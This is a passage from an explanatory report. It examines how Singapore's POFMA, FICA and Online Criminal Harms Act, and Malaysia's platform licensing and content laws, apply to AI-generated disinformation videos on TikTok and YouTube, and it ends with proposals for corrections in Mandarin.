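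The usual order is a Correction Direction, which requires whoever made the false statement to publish a notice saying it is false, even if they believed it. According to the POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*, the original post can stay up, and the office reserves orders to stop or block a statement for more serious cases. Ministers can also order TikTok to show the correction to users in Singapore who open the video, or to block the video there. Only orders to TikTok would be much use against the network, because nobody has publicly identified its operators.

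Section 40 of POFMA also lets a minister order a platform to restrict inauthentic accounts. The Act defines these as accounts controlled by someone other than their apparent holder, where the pretence is meant to mislead users in Singapore. An account in the name of an invented woman would probably qualify. An account called something like "World Finance Today" might not, even if it showed the same woman reading the same script, because it would not present her as its owner.

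The Act's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour also requires an aim to mislead users in Singapore. People who wanted views from Mandarin speakers anywhere could argue that they had no such aim, but they would have to come forward to make that defence.

Anyone who knowingly spreads a falsehood likely to damage the interests listed in the Act also commits a crime, even from abroad. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of S$50,000, or ten years and S$100,000 for someone who used bots or inauthentic accounts to spread it faster. Anyone who takes money for a service knowing that a client will use it to spread falsehoods in Singapore commits a separate offence, and the court must normally also impose a penalty equal to the payment. That offence could apply to a marketing agency that ran the 30 accounts for a client.

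These penalties matter only if the police can find the person. The Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged With Offences Under The Penal Code* (2026) announced such a case in March against a 59-year-old man who posted four videos on his own TikTok account. The police accused him of making false statements and promoting ill will between racial groups.

Someone who objects to a POFMA order must first ask the minister to change or cancel it, and can then appeal to the High Court. The court can set aside a Correction Direction if the appellant did not communicate the statement, if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, or if compliance is technically impossible. Nobody can appeal on the ground that the order was not in the public interest. The order normally stays in force in the meantime, so a politician who receives one during an election campaign may not win an appeal until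 after the vote.

### Foreign campaigns under FICA

An order under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act (FICA) does not require a false statement. Section 20, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, requires that the material reach Singapore, that the activity is or is suspected to be by or for a "foreign principal", and that the order be in the public interest. The home affairs minister decides whether these conditions are met.

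FICA's definition of a foreign principal includes foreign governments, businesses and individuals, so it would cover a supplement seller in Fujian as well as a propaganda office in Beijing. The minister could therefore have acted against the network on a reasonable suspicion that its operators were abroad, without knowing whether they wanted money or influence. The Act also lets the government demand information from technology companies for an investigation, so officials could ask TikTok for the device and login records that outsiders lack.

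The appeal process is more closed than POFMA's. The recipient must first ask the minister to reconsider and, if that fails, has 30 days to appeal to a Reviewing Tribunal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs website. A Supreme Court judge heads the tribunal, but its decision is final, and the ordinary courts can examine little beyond whether officials followed the required procedure. The government defends this arrangement by arguing that the evidence may come from intelligence sources. Outsiders may therefore never learn how good that evidence was.

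Singapore has used FICA against a group of accounts before. In July 2024 the ministry ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block users in Singapore from seeing 95 accounts that had spread false narratives about the country's change of prime minister. The ministry saw possible links to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman and an enemy of Beijing. Mothership (2024) reported that investigators found no evidence that anyone in Singapore was responsible. The network CNA found on TikTok was about a third of that size, and officials could reasonably start with the recordings its accounts had in common.

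Foreigners who act under their own names are easier to deal with than AI presenters because Singapore can refuse them entry. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Formal recourse and review avenues for individuals barred entry to Singapore* (2026), Shanmugam said that the government had not used FICA against people linked to Malaysian civil society groups, but had kept them out of the country when they tried to interfere.

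### Newer powers over criminal and harmful posts

Under Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA), the authorities may issue a direction when they reasonably suspect that online activity is furthering an offence on the Act's list (Singapore Police Force, *Introduction to OCHA*). The threshold is lower for scams and malicious cyber activity, where officers can act if they suspect that someone is preparing either. Recipients of a direction can appeal to a tribunal under the *Online Criminal Harms (Reviewing Tribunals) Rules 2024* (Singapore Statutes Online).

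OCHA would be useful against the network if its operators began selling fake investments. It also covers the promotion of racial hatred, and the videos about ethnic Chinese Malaysians came closer to that than the stories about ports did. But complaining that a government discriminates falls short of inciting hatred of another race, and the police would need more than the claim CNA described to use the law on those grounds.

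Since 2026, individual victims have also been able to complain to an Online Safety Commission, which began work that year under the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025. On 28 July, the commission received a complaint about a TikTok post linking a fitness instructor to the resignation of Faishal Ibrahim, who had been acting minister-in-charge of Muslim affairs. By the next morning it had ordered the post's removal, according to *Online safety watchdog orders removal of TikTok post linking woman to Faishal* (Koh, 2026). CNA's *Online Safety Commission acts against TikTok post linking woman to Faishal's resignation* (2026) reports that the commission determined that "online harmful activity" had taken place.

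That is much faster than most court cases, but it depends on someone having a personal complaint, and a false claim about container shipping has no victim of that kind. A Singaporean whose face the network had copied might be able to use the new law, which covers some kinds of AI-altered material, though the government planned to bring its list of harms into force in stages.

Other laws cover less of what the network did. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Threat Assessment* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists a ban on deepfakes that misrepresent election candidates and a power under the Broadcasting Act to block "egregious" content. Singapore has no general rule requiring labels on AI-generated videos. In August the ministry was still following the technical standards to see whether to require watermarks or provenance records, according to *MDDI's Response to PQ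 on Mandatory Labelling* (2026).

### No order over the Wong videos

The government had faced a similar decision in March, over the AI-generated YouTube videos about Lawrence Wong losing power. In a reply published by MDDI, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, gave three reasons for not issuing POFMA corrections. She said that people living in Singapore would recognise the storylines as made up, that Lianhe Zaobao and CNA had already reported the government's statement, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos it knew of.

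The ministry offered no evidence of how many residents saw through the story about a prime minister's downfall, though many probably did, since Wong was on the news the next evening. In May, Sylvia Lim of the opposition Workers' Party asked whether the government tests deepfakes on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fabricated. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied in *MDDI's Response to PQ on Assessment of AI-generated Deepfake Political Videos* (2026) that officials weigh a range of factors in each case. It described workshops where older people learn to use generative AI safely, but did not mention any such tests.

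YouTube's removals are a better argument, because nobody would see a correction on a deleted video. But the removals covered only the old videos, and the ministry acknowledged that similar ones had resurfaced. Officials could have ordered YouTube to put corrections on the new videos, but they would have had to keep finding them. An order might also have publicised the rumour. POFMA orders make the news in Singapore, and one about the prime minister's resignation would have reached many people who had never seen the videos.

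The same reasoning could explain why there was no public POFMA order in July. TikTok had closed the two sample accounts, the views were modest, and CNA had just told a large audience that the claims were false. The reasoning fits the network less well in one respect, because the Hainan story isn't obviously made up to someone who knows little about shipping. The ministry has not ruled out using POFMA in such cases. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Public Agencies' Preparedness, Response Protocols and Exercises* (September 2026) confirms that the Act may apply to falsehoods in AI-generated images.

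### The 14 blocked posts

In June the government acted more firmly against the posts claiming that Indians were overrunning Singapore. The police used the Online Criminal Harms Act to order Google, Meta and X to block 14 of them for users in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Disabling Directions under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) identifies the suspected offence as knowingly promoting enmity between racial groups, under section 298A of the Penal Code. The posts compared growth in the Indian population to a "concentration of curry". They also used footage of crowds in Little India, which the ministry thought was probably filmed on migrant workers' day off.

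To use OCHA, the police did not have to show that a government was behind the posts, or even that each factual claim in them was false. This made the law convenient, because ministers had no evidence of a state campaign and the footage of the crowds was presumably real. Shanmugam said in August that the platforms had complied.

A reporter asked Edwin Tong, the law minister, whether the order might draw attention to videos that few people had watched. Tong replied that the issue was "not just about traction", because the videos could divide Singaporeans, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Doorstop by Mr Edwin Tong* (2026). He gave no viewing figures. These posts led to an order despite their small audience, while the Wong videos, which had a much larger audience, did not. The reason seems to be race, on which Singapore's government has long been quick to act, more than audience size.

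The public reaction suggests that blocking had a drawback: the announcement gave people an occasion to discuss the posts' subject on Singapore's own news pages. The Online Citizen's *Public response to MHA's OCHA action on anti-Indian content centres on immigration* (2026) describes thousands of comments on mainstream media pages, many about immigration and jobs. The commenters are not a representative sample of the population, and their concerns predated the posts.

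In July, Neo Kok Beng, a nominated member of parliament, asked whether FICA and POFMA were too reactive. Goh answered that the government had several levers, including "going upstream" (Hamzah, 2026, *More fake content, including AI-generated material, has entered online space here*). He presumably meant acting closer to the source, which is difficult when the source is a Chinese app whose users don't live in Singapore.

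### Who receives POFMA orders

Critics complain more broadly that ministers promised to use POFMA against bots and foreign operations, but then used it mainly against their domestic opponents. According to The Online Citizen, Shanmugam told Parliament in 2019 that the bill was aimed chiefly at large technology platforms, and described fake accounts and foreign state actors as the core threat. The site argues that the vast majority of cases since then have involved politicians, independent media and activists.

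The Online Citizen, one of those media outlets, has received POFMA orders, and in 2023 the government made it carry notices warning readers that it had repeatedly published falsehoods. It therefore has a stake in the argument, and it does not count cases by type of target, but its totals for orders come from the POFMA Office. By March 2026 the government had used the law in 89 cases and issued 143 Correction Directions, 39 Targeted Correction Directions to platforms and five General Correction Directions, which spread a correction more widely. The 143 Correction Directions, about three-quarters of these 187 orders, went to people or organisations that had made a statement.

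Ministers have replied that the law applies to falsehoods whoever spreads them. In 2020 S Iswaran, then the communications minister, told Parliament that the first few orders had gone to political figures by coincidence. The government also points out that a Correction Direction leaves the original statement online, so readers can compare it with the correction and make up their own minds.

The way a Correction Direction works explains part of the pattern. It is effective against an identifiable person who lives in Singapore and has reason to fear prosecution. Someone running an anonymous account from another country can ignore it, or abandon the account and open another under a new name. Even a minister with no political motive would therefore find the law easier to use against a local politician than against the people behind an AI newsreader.

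That doesn't fully answer the critics. POFMA includes orders to platforms and restrictions on fake accounts to deal with exactly this difficulty, and the Wong videos would have been a good occasion to use them. The two parts of the criticism also support different responses. Someone who thinks ministers shouldn't decide what is false has little reason to want more orders, even against the network, while someone who thinks the law is too weak on foreign operations wants ministers to use it more.

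### Malaysia's licence and content laws

Malaysia relies more on its regulator's power over the platforms. Since 1 January 2026, the law has treated any social media or messaging service with at least eight million users in Malaysia as licensed, whether or not it applied. Under the previous rules, which began a year earlier, companies had to apply for a licence, and some large ones did not. TikTok already had one. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) can set conditions for licensed platforms and penalise those that break them. For example, licensed platforms must now verify their advertisers' identities, according to Bernama, the state news agency.

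The Online Safety Act 2025 took effect on the same day. It requires licensed platforms to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, provide a way to report it and publish a plan for doing so, with penalties of up to RM10 million. Its list of harmful content includes fraud, child sexual abuse material and content that may promote hostility among the public, but has no general category for false information. The network's videos about discrimination against ethnic Chinese could fall under hostility, but a video about Hainan's free trade port would be hard to fit into any category.

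In August 2025 the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told parliament that rules on labelling AI content would also fall under the Act, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper. He said platforms would have to comply once MCMC had completed the detailed regulations.

Section 233 of Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 prohibits people from posting obscene, indecent, false, menacing or grossly offensive content with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass someone. Since February 2025 the maximum penalty has generally been two years in prison and a fine of RM500,000, ten times the previous fine. Prosecutors would first have to find the person who posted a false story about Malaysia's economy, and would then have trouble using section 233 if the person posted it only to earn money, because the law requires intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass.

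Much of MCMC's work is asking platforms to remove material. The Star's *Over 82,000 immoral social media content removed at MCMC's request since 2022* (2025) reports that platforms removed 37,845 items of false information at its request between January 2022 and July 2025, as well as 7,846 posts on race, religion and royalty. That is about 900 items of false information a month, compared with 89 POFMA cases in more than six years. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one POFMA case may involve several posts and many of MCMC's requests were probably about scams. Singapore publishes its reasons for each POFMA order, but the Malaysian total doesn't show what MCMC considered false or whether it was right.

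At that time the platforms could refuse requests, because they judged each one under their own rules and local law. The licence gives MCMC more leverage over future requests, although a platform may still disagree about whether a post is harmful.

### The videos about the king

In its most prominent dispute over AI content in 2026, MCMC ordered TikTok on 21 May to explain and address its slow response to offensive and false material about the royal institution. It included AI-generated videos and manipulated images linked to an account that falsely claimed a connection with the king, Sultan Ibrahim Iskandar. Associated Press' *Malaysia orders TikTok to explain grossly offensive fake content targeting king* (2026) reports that MCMC had notified TikTok beforehand and still found its moderation inadequate.

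If MCMC's account is right, a licensed platform was slow to act even after the regulator complained about fakes of the king, the country's most protected person. A false story about a Singaporean minister would surely get lower priority. The case also suggests that quick removal depends on someone in authority noticing the videos. The king's office has more reason to watch for fakes of him than anyone has to watch for false videos about port traffic.

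MCMC also treats race as a sensitive subject, so it could have used the same approach against the network's videos about ethnic Chinese Malaysians. It doesn't appear to have done so publicly.

Acting against those videos would raise a difficult question about free speech. Malaysia's Sedition Act makes it an offence to question the special position of the Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, and truth alone is not a defence. The law leaves some room to criticise how the government carries out its policies, but an economist who argues that preferences for these groups have held the country back may run a similar risk to someone who posts a video of an AI-generated newsreader saying the same. If MCMC removed such a video because of its subject, it would be hard to tell whether it was fighting disinformation or suppressing a complaint that many Chinese Malaysians sincerely share.

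In a related argument, rights groups such as ARTICLE 19 say that vague words in section 233, like "offensive", let officials prosecute critics, and that licensed platforms will delete lawful posts to keep the regulator's goodwill. In 2021 the activist Heidy Quah was charged under section 233 for a June 2020 Facebook post about conditions in immigration detention. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal ruled in her case that the words "offensive" and "annoy" in the earlier version of the section were unconstitutional. The government appealed the ruling.

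The government replies that it introduced the licence to deal with scams, cyberbullying and sexual crimes against children, and that Malaysians remain free to criticise it. The priority categories in the Online Safety Act are child sexual abuse material and financial fraud, which supports this account. However, a later minister could use the same powers for other aims, and officials had already used section 233 to charge Quah, who was not accused of any of those crimes.

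### Monitoring and correction in Mandarin

Benjamin Ang, the national security researcher, has proposed a different approach, which is to find false stories early and answer them in the audience's language. In his RSIS commentary on the earlier wave of videos, he argues that most experts monitor the internet in English and so miss the first signs of a campaign in Mandarin, Malay or Tamil. A government statement in English may then never reach the people who watched the video, and if it does, the video's makers can present it as an attempt by an English-speaking elite to suppress the truth.

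Ang considers the videos misleading but "not explicitly illegal", and therefore beyond regulation. He is probably right about gloomy opinions on Singapore's future, but a minister can use POFMA to correct a false factual claim, such as an invented diplomatic mission, even if nobody has committed a crime. His proposal doesn't depend on this point, since a correction in Mandarin can address misleading opinions as well as false claims.

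His evidence for the gap is mostly indirect. He cites research in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review which found that most monitoring and debunking is done in the languages of rich Western countries, and reports that platforms' filters miss slang and cultural context in other languages. Studies by Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies show that language proficiency shapes how residents follow the news. None of this measures how long a false story in Mandarin circulates in Singapore before somebody corrects it.

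The 2026 cases partly contradict Ang, because Mandarin-speaking journalists noticed two of them first. Lianhe Zaobao, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, reported on the Wong videos before CNA did. *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy* (Fawzi, 2026) dates the Zaobao article to 5 February. Channel 8 covered the fake Jack Ma videos in Mandarin three months before CNA's English report. The network supports Ang's argument better, since its videos had been on TikTok for nine months when CNA published its findings.

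The larger gap may be between newspaper and TikTok audiences. Lianhe Zaobao readers could have learned about the Wong videos in Chinese, but people who get their news from a video feed would probably have missed the article. Malaysia also has several Chinese-language daily newspapers and faces the same problem. A correction would have to be a short video that holds people's attention for as long as the original did.

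Ang therefore suggests that community figures who already have an audience correct stories and explain the makers' methods in advance. A small programme has tried something similar. Temasek Foundation's *19 TikTok creators from Southeast Asia join forces to counter online misinformation* (2025) describes seven months of training and mentoring for creators from Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia with a combined following of more than 15 million. The training began in August 2025, overlapping with the network's first months. But the announcement gives no results, and creators who speak Malay or Indonesian would be little help against a video in Mandarin.

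Singapore's government puts more of its effort into established media. The Online Citizen's *Josephine Teo touts state-funded media as bulwark against misinformation* (2026) reports that Teo called public service media indispensable against AI-driven falsehoods and mentioned The Straits Times' work with government agencies on its question-and-answer series, AskST. These newsrooms have staff and a large audience, which most volunteers lack. Viewers who distrust the government may not accept even an accurate correction from a broadcaster it owns. An independent Mandarin-speaking economist might persuade them more easily, though nobody seems to have tested this in Singapore.

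Psychological research gives the proposal some support. In the few experiments that allow a comparison, corrections reduced the effect of repetition more than labels did. Because the makers reuse scripts, one good correction of the Hainan story could answer every account that told it, and fact-checkers could find the other copies with software that transcribes Mandarin speech. To judge whether the approach works, researchers could record when each false story first appeared, when a correction in Mandarin followed, and how many of the original viewers saw both. TikTok has the viewing records needed for that count.
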